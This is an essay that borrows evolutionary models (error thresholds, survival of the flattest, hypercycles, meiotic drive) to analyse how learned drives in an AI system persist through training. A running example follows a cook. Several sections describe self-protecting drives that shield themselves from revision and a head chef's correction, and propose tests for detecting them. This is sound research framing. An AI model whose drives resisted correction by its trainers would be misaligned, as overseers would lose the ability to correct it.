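To test for a threshold among drives, researchers would have to raise the revision rate without changing each drive's reward, perhaps by adding random noise to a network's weights between updates. They would also need to measure the drives' shares, growth factors and revision rates separately. Eigen's model would pass the test if a drive with a growth factor of 1.05 disappeared once its revision rate exceeded 4.8 percent and did not return while the rate stayed above that level.

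## Robust drives compared with self-protecting drives

When revision is fast, the unorganised pool outlasts every drive because further revision does it no harm. A working drive can share part of this advantage if it is robust, meaning that most of its revised versions still work. Unlike self-protection, which makes revisions less frequent, robustness makes each revision less harmful.

### A robust drive in the running example

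Suppose the cook also has a robust drive F, a loose habit of checking each dish in some way before it leaves the kitchen. Revision changes a tenth of F in every round, as it does with the ordinary drive A. But 80 percent of these revisions are harmless. They replace tasting with smelling, or one spoon with another, and the new version earns the same praise and is just as robust, so it still counts as F. Only the other 20 percent fall into the pool. If *h* is the harmful fraction of revisions,

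retained growth = *w* × (1 − *uh*).

F has a growth factor of 1.03, so its retained growth is 1.03 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.20), or 1.009.

| | Growth factor | Revision rate | Harmful fraction | Retained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive A | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.990 |
| Self-protecting drive P | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.029 |
| Robust drive F | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.009 |
| P with its protection overridden | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.945 |

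F beats both A and the pool, and would settle at a share of 31 percent against the pool. P beats F. Both drives lose 2 percent of their influence per round, so the one that earns more reward wins.

The order changes if something overrides P's protection. For example, a new head chef might stand at the stove and correct the cook's hands, so that brushing off complaints no longer protects P. P's retained growth then drops to 0.945, and F gains on it by 6.8 percent each evening. Even if P starts with 99 times as much influence, F catches up in about 70 evenings. A partial override is enough, because F grows faster than P once P's revision rate passes 3.9 percent.

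F's advantage over A also depends on the revision rate. If revision took less than 7.8 percent of each drive, A would beat F because its reward is higher. The ranking of F and P is the same at every revision rate, as long as P blocks four fifths of all revision. The reduction principle, which favours lower rates of change near equilibrium, helps P but not F, because F changes as often as A does.

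The losses alone would not distinguish F from P, but the habits themselves would differ. After 50 rounds, only 1.4 percent of F would still be in its original form, compared with all of the surviving P.

### Survival of the flattest

F's victory over A is a small example of survival of the flattest. On a fitness landscape, a robust type sits on a low, broad peak and a fast but fragile one on a high, narrow peak. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the effect with two strains whose mutations are all either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 percent of strain A's offspring survive and 60 percent of strain B's, so strain B grows about 10 percent faster. If nearly all offspring carry one, strain B grows about twice as fast. If strain A copies itself 1.5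 times as fast as strain B, we calculate that strain A wins until about 91 percent of offspring are mutants, and strain B wins above that.

The best-known test used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. As Wilke and Adami recount, researchers evolved forty strains for 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a high one. To make the test of robustness demanding, they then chose the twelve pairs in which the low-mutation strain had the greatest speed advantage. It copied itself at least 50 percent faster than its partner in all twelve, and more than ten times faster in two. When the paired strains competed directly, the faster one always won at low mutation rates and always went extinct at high rates.

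In one pair, the slower strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per genome, so the speed of a strain's best individual does not by itself predict the winner. Wilke and Adami point out that researchers can predict this crossover without a contest by measuring how each strain's average fitness falls as its mutation rate rises and finding where the two curves meet.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and questioned the crossover rates. Each program starts a contest with a random priority for processor time, and the original experiments had used the same list of priorities in every contest between a given pair. Comas and colleagues drew a new list each time. Slower strains could still win at high mutation rates, but the exact crossover depended on these starting priorities. It was higher than before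 in eight of eleven pairs and averaged about 2.0 mutations per genome. In one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and the twelfth pair showed no clear pattern.

Comas and colleagues also doubted that the effect occurs in real RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer. They treat that level as the viruses' error threshold and argue that a crossover can be observed only at or below it.

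In a model by Tejero and colleagues, two families compete, each with a best type and a set of mutants, and neither family can mutate into the other. In family A, the best type has a growth factor of 10 and the mutants 6. In family B, whose best type is more robust, the figures are 8 and 5. As the error rate per symbol rises, the lead passes from A to B and then back to A, so the family with the more robust best type leads only at intermediate error rates.

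| Error rate per symbol | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.8% | Family A | Its best type grows fastest |
| 2.8% to 4.1% | Family B | Its best type loses less to mutation |
| Above 4.1% | Family A | Its mutants lose nothing to further mutation |

Family A passes its own error threshold at 3.4 percent, while B is ahead. A loses its best type there, which later allows it to win because its mutants are the most robust competitors. Tejero and colleagues suggest using "error catastrophe" for a takeover by mutants within one family and "survival of the flattest" for competition between separate families. In the cook, the pool beats A through an error catastrophe, and F beats A through survival of the flattest. Aston and colleagues distinguish the error threshold from the critical mutation rate, at which a population leaves a higher peak but can still hold a flatter one.

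Flatness alone doesn't guarantee success. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulated contests between steep and flat families of replicating sequences with comparable overall replication rates. The steep family won every contest except one, in which it was very close to its error threshold.

A robust type must also be able to spread while it is rare and slower than its neighbours. Wilke and Adami report that an invader's own speed makes little difference, because its chances depend on the whole family of mutants it will produce. F could therefore spread from a low level once P's protection fails, if some F remains or arises again. While P is in control, F's influence relative to P's shrinks by about 2 percent a round.

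### Tests in viruses

Evidence from real viruses was weak when Wilke and Adami reviewed it. In an experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus, one strain took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. Robustness could explain this, but so could chance or an advantage that depended on the strain's frequency.

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, ran a more careful test with two populations of the same virus. They measured the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A contained the fittest clones but also many poor ones, while population B's clones clustered around intermediate values. B might have varied less in fitness because it mutated less often or because its mutations did less harm. To find out which, they sequenced parts of the genome and found about twice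 as many mutations in B as in A. Robustness, unlike a lower mutation rate, could explain why B had more mutations but varied less in fitness.

The researchers then put the two populations in competition. A won under normal conditions. When they added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations, B did better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also helped B compete against A. B was still the more variable population after treatment, so it had not won by keeping the drug's mutations out of its genome.

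Another experiment measured the rate of harmful mutations separately from their effect. The researchers started 24 lines from each population and repeatedly grew each line from a single small colony, which prevents selection from removing most harmful mutations. The estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly between A and B, but the average harm per mutation did (0.443 in A and 0.061 in B). In our terms, B resembles F, and its advantage did not come from a lower revision rate.

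This is good evidence that robustness can determine which virus outcompetes another, at least when a drug raises the mutation rate. It also limits the objection by Comas and colleagues, which concerned natural mutation rates. The experiment does not show how often robustness evolves in response to such drugs, because the two populations differed before treatment. Tejero and colleagues call that question contentious and cite a study of lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus whose title reports no evidence of selection for robustness during treatment.

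### Flat minima and gradient noise

In neural networks, the counterpart to a broad fitness peak is a flat minimum. Training adjusts the weights toward a minimum, a set of weights where no small change reduces the error. The minimum is *flat* if small changes hardly raise the error and *sharp* if they raise it steeply. Large networks usually have many minima with nearly the same error. Stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are noisy because each is computed from a small random batch of examples, tends to find flat ones.

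Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, explain this tendency with a model of two weights, *x* and *y*. The error is

*U* = ½λ(*x*)*y*²,

which describes a valley. Every point on its floor, where *y* = 0, has zero error, but the walls are steeper where λ is larger. On the floor itself, the gradient gives no reason to prefer one position to another. Noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls, however, and there the slope along the valley is no longer zero. Its value is ½λ′(*x*)*y*², where λ′ is the rate at which λ changes along the valley. Gradient descent moves against this slope, towards gentler walls, whether the noise made *y* positive or negative. Random knocks across the valley therefore produce a steady push along it.

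In real training the noise is stronger in steep directions than in flat ones. If its variance across the valley is Δ, and κ times the variance along it, the weights behave as if training minimised

*U* + ½Δ(κ − 1) ln λ(*x*).

The added term penalises sharpness whenever κ is above 1. For example, if κ is 5, the weights are 16 times as likely to be near a given point on the floor as near a point where λ is four times as large.

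Yang and colleagues then tilted the valley so that the point with the lowest error was not the flattest. Training settled at the lowest point when there was little noise and at flatter points with slightly higher error when there was more. Beyond a further limit, the weights never settled. The shift to flatter points occurred when the learning rate times the strength of the batch noise passed a critical value, 0.0005 in one example.

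The first change resembles the crossover between fast and robust strains, since in both cases more noise favours a slightly worse but flatter solution. But a network has a single set of weights that moves through the valley, so it can reach a flat minimum without any competition between drives.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) propose that flat minima reflect redundancy. A network that recognises a handwritten 7 by several separate features can lose one feature and still recognise it. Digital organisms seem to become robust partly through redundancy, which Wilke and Adami mention as a possible route, along with the loss of highly optimised functions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that, in many cases, up to 30 percent of mutations became harmless as the programs adapted to a high mutation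 rate. The programs changed so that damage to one vital section interfered less with the others.

To test the redundancy idea, Kucharavy and colleagues trained small networks on eight of the ten digits and later introduced the other two. The networks with flatter minima coped better with corrupted images. They did no better on the new digits, and they learned the new digits no faster after accounting for their better performance on the old ones. This suggests that flatness makes a network tolerant of damage without making it more general. However, the flatter networks also trained with some of their inputs and internal signals randomly switched off. This directly teaches a network to tolerate missing information, so flatness may not be why they coped better with corrupted images.

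Flatness and generality can go together in other settings. In a model by Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, each member of an evolving population meets a randomly chosen environment in every generation, much as each training step uses a random batch. Some genotypes do very well in some environments and badly in others, while generalists do moderately well in all of them. If a population has *N* members, average fitness *f* and an average variance *V* in fitness across environments, its effective size is approximately

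*N* / (1 + *V*/*f*²).

A population of specialists has a larger *V*, so chance is more likely to change it. In simulations with 128 members, random exposure produced more generalists than evolution in the average environment did. The surviving genotypes were also flatter, although the equations contain no term that favors flatness. In this model, flat regions happen to contain the genotypes whose fitness varies least between environments. Flatness and generality need not be linked in a landscape without that coincidence, which may be why Kucharavy and colleagues found no link.

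### Networks that copy themselves

Robustness and protection can also evolve together. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a 100-bit genotype that encoded its design but not its weights. In every generation, the networks learned to classify handwritten digits and to copy genotypes. A network's accuracy on the digits determined how many offspring it had, and its copying errors became their mutations. Offspring died if their genotype produced a program that would not run.

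The networks became more robust over the experiment, as lethal mutations became rarer and harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common. The average mutation rate also fell, from about 7 errors per copy to 0.04. Part of this fall came from a form of self-protection, in which mutations made networks devote more of their training to copying and slightly reduced their accuracy.

One mutant shows why accurate copying mattered. It shifted part of the network from copying to classification, which raised classification accuracy from 0.93 to 0.96. But copying errors rose from under 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and the survival rate of offspring fell from 0.999 to 0.063. Fitness in this experiment is classification accuracy times survival, a product much like retained growth, so it dropped from 0.93 to 0.06.

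Shvartzman and Ram interpret the decline in lethal mutations as survival of the flattest. The decline is weaker evidence than the contests between digital organisms, because robustness and average fitness rose together and nobody showed a more robust network displacing one that reproduced faster. By the end, at least 96 percent of copies contained no errors, so robustness would have brought little further benefit. As in Hintze's experiments with language models, whole networks reproduced, not individual drives.

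### Why a flat solution need not be a lasting drive

Flatness describes the error around a set of weights, so it depends on how a network encodes its behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product should be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every input as weights of 10 and 0.1. But if the error is (*ab* − 1)², its curvature in the direction of *b* is 2*a*², which is 2 for the first pair and 200 for the second. The two networks therefore differ in sharpness even though they have the same dispositions. Kucharavy and colleagues rescaled each layer before measuring flatness, which reduces this problem but does not make flatness a property of drives.

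A flat minimum protects performance, but a drive can change while performance stays the same. If the head chef is present throughout training, a cook who tastes the food for its flavour earns the same reward as one who tastes it only because the chef is watching. In a network, the weights for these two drives might lie in the same flat minimum. Noise could then move the network from one drive to the other without raising the error, so flatness would make the original drive easier to lose.

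Robustness to random changes may not help against directed ones. Four fifths of F's revisions are harmless because they change how the cook checks a dish. If a head chef set out to stop all checking, every revision would do harm, and F's retained growth would fall to 1.03 × 0.90 = 0.927, below even that of an overridden P. Similarly, a flat minimum stops being a minimum if the training objective changes enough, and the new gradient can then push the weights steadily away.

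A drive that persists through training may be protecting itself, but it may also earn higher reward, be robust, or have faced no pressure because the training examples never favoured a change. Even finding that the drive's weights barely moved would not distinguish self-protection from a lack of pressure.

The virus experiments suggest how to test for robustness and self-protection separately. Researchers could add noise directly to the weights behind a drive, which the network's behaviour cannot prevent. A robust drive should mostly keep working, while a fragile one should fail whether or not it normally protects itself. To detect self-protection, they would then have to block the behaviour that supposedly shields the drive, keep the drive's reward the same, and see whether ordinary training starts to change the drive faster.

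## Coalitions of drives that support one another

A drive can also last because other drives create the conditions in which learning strengthens it. The mathematics of such coalitions comes from attempts to solve Eigen's paradox, in which molecules short enough to survive inaccurate copying are too short to encode the enzymes that would copy them accurately. Several short molecules could together encode these enzymes, but they compete for the same raw materials, so only the fastest-growing type survives and the information in the others is lost.

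### A closed loop of helpers

Eigen and Schuster, in *The Hypercycle*, proposed a way for the different types to survive together. In a hypercycle, each type of molecule speeds up the copying of the next, and the last speeds up the copying of the first. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, write the change in member *i*'s share as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[*Q*(*A*ᵢ + *K*ᵢ*x*ᵢ₋₁) − Φ].

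Here *A*ᵢ is the rate at which the member copies itself unaided, *K*ᵢ is the strength of the help it gets from the previous member, *Q* is the fraction of copies that are accurate, and Φ is the population's average growth rate. The *K*ᵢ term, which makes each member's growth rate depend on the previous member's share, is the only addition to the replicator equation with losses to mutation.

This dependence keeps the members together. Suppose a loop has two members that cannot copy themselves unaided. If the first becomes rare, the second must be common, so the first gets plenty of help and grows quickly while the second gets little. In a longer loop, the correction must pass through all the other members and can arrive too late. With perfect copying and equal help, a small disturbance to a balanced loop of *n* members grows at a rate proportional to cos(360°/*n*). For two or three members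 this is negative, so the disturbance dies away. For four it is zero, and weaker effects still restore the balance. For five or more it is positive, and the members take turns being common. Between turns, some become so rare that chance can eliminate them, which breaks the loop. Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that perhaps half a dozen types could coexist this way.

Mutual help also makes a whole loop grow faster as it becomes more common. In the *Hypercycle* model, a loop's growth rate is its efficiency multiplied by its abundance. A new loop ten times as efficient as an established one therefore gains on it only if it starts with more than one eleventh of the total. Below that share, it disappears. With constant growth rates, a better type would gain from any starting share. *Hypercycle* calls the result "once-for-ever" selection and suggests that it explains why life has a single genetic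 code.

### The accuracy a loop needs

Most early work on hypercycles assumed perfect copying. Campos, Fontanari and Stadler, in *Error propagation in the hypercycle*, added errors that turn members into useless molecules, which still copy themselves. They found that the required copying accuracy falls as the strength of mutual help, *K*, increases. When help is strong, a loop of *n* members needs an accuracy of roughly 2√(*n*/*K*), so a loop of four members with a *K* of 1,600 needs only about one copy in ten to be correct.

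However, the help has to be very strong. In one of their cases, one member copies itself ten times as fast as the useless molecules and can support an open chain of four types, in which the last type helps none of the others. Closing the chain into a loop makes it more resistant to errors only if *K* exceeds 387. Campos and colleagues find it hard to argue that such efficient helpers existed before life began.

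Silvestre and Fontanari (2008), in *The information capacity of hypercycles*, give every molecule, useful or not, an unaided growth rate of 1. A loop can then survive only if

*KQ*² ≥ 4*n*(1 − *Q*).

They simulated a loop of twelve members with a *K* of 1,000. It kept oscillating until the accuracy fell to 19.6 percent, exactly the limit given by the formula. They have not proved that the formula holds for long loops.

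The condition also limits the total information. If each molecule has *L* symbols and each symbol has a small chance *u* of an error, 1 − *Q* is about *uL*, so *n* × *L* cannot exceed roughly *K*/(4*u*). Using more molecules forces each to be shorter, and the total stays about the same.

### Two drives that strengthen each other

Suppose the cook has a drive to seek approval and another to avoid conflict. To get approval, the cook asks colleagues what they think of every dish, which leads to many small disagreements. The cook gives in, and the relief strengthens the drive to avoid conflict. Giving in also keeps the colleagues friendly, so they offer praise when the cook next asks, which strengthens the drive to seek approval.

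We give each drive a growth factor of 1 plus half the other drive's share, and a revision rate of 5 percent. The unorganised pool keeps its usual growth factor of 1.00. These numbers are invented, like those for the cook's other drives. Without its partner, either drive would grow no faster than the pool and would lose 5 percent of its influence to revision each round. If both drives have the same share *x*, each one's retained growth is 0.95 × (1 + 0.5*x*), and the average growth factor is 1 + *x*².

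| Share of each drive | Retained growth | Average growth factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.998 | 1.010 | Both drives shrink |
| 15.7% | 1.025 | 1.025 | Balance, but any disturbance grows |
| 25% | 1.069 | 1.063 | Both drives grow |
| 31.8% | 1.101 | 1.101 | Stable balance |
| 40% | 1.140 | 1.160 | Both drives shrink |

An established pair therefore settles at about 64 percent of the cook's influence. But if both drives start below 15.7 percent, they disappear, because neither creates enough occasions for the other. As with a self-protecting drive that needs influence to work, something else would have to establish the pair first, such as a year under a bad-tempered head chef.

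The share of a single drive, P, shrinks gradually to zero as its revision rate approaches the error threshold, but the pair's share drops from 47 percent to zero when the revision rate passes a limit. Silvestre and Fontanari's condition becomes *K*(1 − *u*)² ≥ 8*u*, where *u* is now the revision rate of a whole drive and *K* is 0.5. This puts the limit at 5.6 percent. Doubling the strength of the help raises it to 10.1 percent.

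### Free riders and short cuts

Now suppose the cook also likes telling jokes. Colleagues laugh as long as the kitchen is friendly, so joking benefits from conflict avoidance just as approval-seeking does. But joking doesn't strengthen conflict avoidance in return, because jokes don't create disagreements for the cook to avoid. Joking is the counterpart of a *parasite*, a molecule that replicates with help from one member of a hypercycle but doesn't help the next.

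If joking gets exactly as much help as approval-seeking and has the same revision rate, the ratio between the two stays constant. The pair survives if joking is small, but if joking is more than about a quarter the size of approval-seeking, there is no stable balance and all three drives dwindle.

If joking gets slightly more help from conflict avoidance, with a growth factor of 1 plus 0.6 times conflict avoidance's share, it gains on approval-seeking by 2.7 percent an evening at first. As approval-seeking declines, fewer disagreements arise and conflict avoidance weakens. Joking, the free rider, displaces approval-seeking but then disappears along with conflict avoidance, because the kitchen becomes less friendly and jokes lose their audience. With a multiplier of 0.4 instead of 0.6, joking would lose to approval-seeking.

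This dependence on the strength of the help may explain why *Hypercycle* describes loops as resistant to parasites in one passage and vulnerable to them in another. Szilágyi and colleagues say that a parasite that receives strong enough help can destroy a loop. Parasites also often replicate faster. In an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, the genome of the Qβ virus replicated in a test tube where it no longer had to do anything useful. It lost its function by the fourth transfer to a fresh tube, and eventually evolved into a molecule a fifth as long that replicated 15 times as fast.

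A *short cut* arises when a member starts to help one further along the loop than its neighbour. The members in between lose their support and die out. *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* explains that repeated short cuts eventually leave a single type of molecule, which holds very little of the original information. Short loops have an advantage because fewer members share the help. If *n* equally common members make up a total share *S*, each gets help of *KS*/*n*, so halving the number of members doubles the help each remaining member gets. A short cut would occur in the cook's pair if each compliment made the cook want another, because approval-seeking could then strengthen itself without conflict avoidance.

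The biologist John Maynard Smith raised a more basic objection, that selection does not favour giving help. A molecule benefits directly from a change that makes it easier to copy, but a change that makes it a better helper benefits the next member of the loop, and any benefit that returns goes equally to versions that help less. Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that "the hypercycle does not work" and recommend abandoning it as an explanation for how early life stored its information.

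### Space and compartments

Parasites do less damage if molecules interact only with their neighbours. In simulations by Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg, large hypercycles on a surface formed rotating spirals that pushed parasites out to their edges, where the parasites decayed. A parasite that started exactly at the centre could kill a spiral, but neighbouring spirals then took over the space. Short cuts still outcompeted longer loops, and a new hypercycle still could not displace an established one.

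The *stochastic corrector model* replaces the loop with compartments. Two types of molecule replicate inside small membrane bubbles called vesicles. One type replicates faster, so its share rises within every vesicle, but a vesicle needs both types to grow and grows best with a particular mixture. When a vesicle reaches a certain size, it splits in two and its molecules are divided at random between the halves. Daughter vesicles that get a better mixture grow and divide sooner.

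For example, suppose a vesicle holds seven fast molecules and three slow ones and divides into two groups of five. One daughter always gets at least two slow molecules, so its share of them is at least 40 percent, compared with 30 percent in the parent. Chance has partly corrected the imbalance. In a vesicle with thousands of molecules, both daughters would have almost the same mixture as the parent. The model therefore works only if the vesicles are small, divide before the faster type takes over, and exchange hardly any molecules.

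Selection among vesicles gives helpers an advantage they lack in the hypercycle, because a helper's benefits stay in its vesicle. Szilágyi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the stochastic corrector tolerated higher rates of harmful mutation than hypercycles in compartments did, although the hypercycles reached a higher average fitness. They also cite an estimate that a simple cell of this kind could maintain about 100 genes. According to *Hypercycle*, however, compartments do not remove the error threshold.

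### Cooperating RNA in the laboratory

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with one RNA molecule that encodes an enzyme for copying RNA. They put it in tiny water droplets in oil. In each round, they let the RNA replicate for five hours, diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them to mix their contents. After 240 rounds, the population contained three lineages that made the enzyme and two parasitic lineages that did not. All five had coexisted fairly stably for about 50 rounds, and the enzyme from one lineage could copy every other member. When the researchers restarted the experiment with one RNA from each lineage, one of the enzyme-making RNAs soon disappeared, but the other four RNAs lasted for at least 22 rounds.

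Parasites did not destroy this molecular replication network and may have helped it to grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports simulations in which a host with a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than two hosts that copied each other.

Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, used a pair more like the cook's. One RNA encoded the copying enzyme, and the other encoded an enzyme that makes a raw material for copying. The pair lasted 46 rounds in one experiment and 79 in the next. To hold back parasites, the researchers diluted the droplets 100-fold instead of fivefold whenever the RNA became too concentrated. In a control run without this extra dilution, parasites multiplied until neither cooperating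 RNA was detectable.

By round 79, some of the RNAs had joined end to end. All 47 of the joined copies that Ueda and colleagues sequenced contained both complete genes, and their pattern of mutations showed that they had been replicating for some time as a partly separate lineage. The joined RNAs were still less than a tenth as common as either separate RNA.

Neither experiment produced a true hypercycle. In Ueda's pair, both enzymes serve every RNA in the droplet, which is closer to the stochastic corrector model. Another well-known system uses *ribozymes* (RNA molecules that act as enzymes) that can assemble one another from fragments. *Hypercycle* describes an experiment in which ribozymes that assembled copies of themselves grew faster than a cooperative network when the two were kept apart, but slower when they were mixed. Mathis, Ramprasad and colleagues (2017), in *Prebiotic RNA Network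 Formation*, used measured reaction rates to simulate all 560 groups of three that 16 versions of this ribozyme can form. In 167 groups, all three members grew faster together than alone, and in another 256, two of the three did. This system favored cooperation from the start, since no version directly inhibits another.

Szathmáry (2013), in *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation*, warns against calling these ribozyme networks hypercycles. In a hypercycle, existing copies of a molecule replicate with the help of another molecule, so the growth term multiplies two concentrations. A ribozyme can assemble another from fragments even if no copy of the product exists yet, so the growth term contains only the helper's concentration. Hordijk (2016) calls such a network an *autocatalytic set*. Results on coexistence and early winners in hypercycles do not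 automatically apply to it.

### Compartments in a learner

The experiments all concern molecules, so applying these models to drives is an analogy. Szathmáry's distinction still matters for the cook. If approval-seeking creates occasions that strengthen an existing tendency to avoid conflict, the growth of that tendency depends on the shares of both drives, as in a hypercycle. If approval-seeking teaches the cook to avoid conflict from scratch, the growth depends only on the share of approval-seeking, and the 15.7 percent threshold no longer applies.

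A compartment in a learner would have to hold a group of drives together and let the whole group succeed or fail according to its mixture. Different situations do only part of this, because they do not divide or produce offspring. If the cook jokes only at the grill, joking can ruin the pair of drives there while the pair survives in the pastry section. This resembles the way space protects a hypercycle, as long as habits from the pastry section can spread back to the grill.

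Whole networks make better compartments because engineers can select among them. If engineers train many copies of a network, discard the worst and make altered copies of the best, a free rider that lowers a network's performance disappears along with that network. A free rider that doesn't lower performance would survive. Ordinary training of a single network doesn't select among networks in this way.

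Two drives could also fuse, as Ueda's RNAs did. A cook who always agrees with people in order to be liked has one habit instead of two, so a free rider can no longer displace one and leave the other.

A learner may also solve Maynard Smith's problem without compartments, because many learning methods credit an action with rewards that arrive later. If the cook's request for an opinion leads to an argument, and giving in then brings relief, such a method could strengthen the asking as well as the giving in. It would then strengthen approval-seeking directly for helping to bring about the relief, but not joking, which did not contribute.

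## Selfish genes inside a genome as a model of self-serving drives

Accurate credit holds back free-riding drives such as joking, unless a drive can collect credit that its rivals earned. Some genes similarly get into more than half of an animal's or plant's offspring, often harming the animal or plant. Other genes in the same genome sometimes evolve to suppress them.

### Fair meiosis and meiotic drive

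Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that leads to eggs, sperm and pollen, which have only one copy. It is normally fair, meaning that each copy ends up in half of the eggs, sperm or pollen. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* (Martí and Larracuente, 2023) explains that if meiosis is fair, and we ignore mutation and chance, a gene becomes more common only by benefiting the body.

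*Meiotic drive* departs from this fairness. Some drivers act in males by disabling sperm that lack them. Others act in females, where only one of the four products of meiosis becomes an egg and the driver tends to end up in that one. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe an abnormal maize chromosome that reaches 70 to 83 percent of a female plant's offspring this way.

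Suppose a driver has frequency *p* among eggs and sperm, and individuals mate at random. Individuals with one copy (heterozygotes) pass it on with probability *k*. Individuals with two copies (homozygotes) have their fitness reduced by *s*. In the next generation the driver's frequency is

*p*′ = [*p*²(1 − *s*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*k*] / (1 − *sp*²),

where the denominator is the average fitness. While the driver is rare, almost nobody has two copies, so *p*′ is about 2*kp*. The driver therefore spreads whenever *k* exceeds one half, however badly it harms homozygotes. Setting *p*′ equal to *p* gives the frequency at which it settles:

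*p* = (2*k* − 1)/*s*.

If *s* is below 2*k* − 1, this value is above 1 and the driver goes to fixation. If all homozygotes die, *s* is 1 and the driver settles at a frequency of 2*k* − 1, which is 80 percent for *k* = 0.9. At that frequency, 64 percent of embryos inherit two copies and die, but selection does not reduce the driver's frequency any further.

This result depends on the harm falling only on homozygotes. If heterozygotes also lose a fraction *c* of their fitness, a rare driver spreads only if 2*k*(1 − *c*) is above 1. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* reports that the maize driver always invaded when it harmed only homozygotes, but reached fixation for only about 1.5 percent of parameter values. In the general case, where heterozygotes could also lose fitness, it invaded for only about 6 percent of parameter values.

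### The mouse *t* haplotype

The *t* haplotype is a version of part of chromosome 17 in house mice. It damages the tails of sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports on a population in which embryos with two copies die. The simple model predicts that 89 percent of surviving newborns will carry one copy, but over four and a half years, 11.8 percent of 3,126 newborns carried it.

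Part of the gap arises because females pass *t* on fairly. If *y* is the fraction of surviving mice with a copy, *t* is in a fraction *ky* of sperm but only *y*/2 of eggs. The steady state is then

*y* = 1 − √(1/*k* − 1),

which is 67 percent for *k* = 0.9 and agrees with the 66 percent in the researchers' own model.

Competition between males can explain the rest. Of 682 litters, 47 percent had more than one father, and Manser and colleagues estimate that in 61 percent the mother had mated with several males. Much of the sperm of a male that carries *t* is damaged, and in laboratory tests such males fathered only about 11 percent of the offspring when they competed with a normal male.

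| | Surviving newborns that carry *t* |
|---|---|
| Model with drive in both sexes | 89% |
| Model with drive in males only | 67% |
| Same model with sperm competition | 0% in the long run |
| Observed average | 11.8% |

In the model, *t* dies out if more than 58 percent of litters involve several mates. The estimate of 61 percent is only just above this, and both figures are uncertain, so *t* may not die out. But it did decline during the study, as the model predicts.

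This restraint on *t* may be an accident. The researchers found almost no heritable variation in how often females mated with several males, and no sign that selection favoured such mating. *Controlling invasive rodents via synthetic gene drive and the role of polyandry* reports little to no evidence of genes that prevent the sperm damage, even though *t* has existed for over two million years.

### The parliament of genes

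The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in 1971 that genes that suppress a driver should usually evolve. Most genes in a body gain nothing from a driver and share the harm it does, so selection favours a mutation in any of them that stops it. Leigh called the genes that share this harm a *parliament* because they greatly outnumber the driver. The metaphor refers only to their numbers, since one successful mutation is enough to stop the driver.

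*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) tested this idea with models of genes that gain by distorting a trait. It divides the genome into a *cabal*, the genes that would benefit from a given distortion, and a *commonwealth*, all the other genes. If the distortion is an excess of daughters, for example, genes on the X chromosome belong to the cabal because fathers pass their X only to daughters.

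In the basic model, a distorter that nothing opposes spreads to everyone and lowers each individual's fitness by *c*ₜ. A suppressor in the commonwealth removes the distortion at a cost of *c*ₛ. While it is rare, it grows in each generation by the factor

(1 − *c*ₛ)/(1 − *c*ₜ),

so it spreads if suppression costs less than the distortion. This also explains why stronger distortion attracts faster suppression. With *c*ₛ at 1 percent, a suppressor of a distorter that costs 2 percent takes about 680 generations to become a thousand times as common. If the distorter costs 30 percent, the same increase takes 20 generations.

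Distorters also tend to evolve to be stronger, since a stronger version gets into more offspring. They stop getting stronger when any further gain in transmission would be offset by an equal loss from having fewer offspring. By then, most will have passed the threshold for suppression, provided suppression reduces fitness only slightly. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter no longer gains anything and disappears. If the suppressor is always active, however, the distorter becomes harmless and can persist unseen.

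Scott and West found the same pattern in three more specific models. These covered an X chromosome that biases the sex ratio, a gene for helping others that is active only when it comes from the mother, and a gene on a bacterial plasmid (a small piece of DNA that can move between cells) that makes its host produce a substance that benefits neighbouring cells.

In the next version of the model, new distorters and suppressors keep arising. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome and both kinds of mutation are equally likely per gene, the average distortion is approximately θ/(1 − θ) of a distorter's full strength. The X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus make up about 4 percent of a human female's genes, so a cabal of these genes would produce an average distortion of about 4 percent of full strength. Genome size and mutation rate cancel out because increasing either one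 makes distorters and suppressors appear faster by the same factor.

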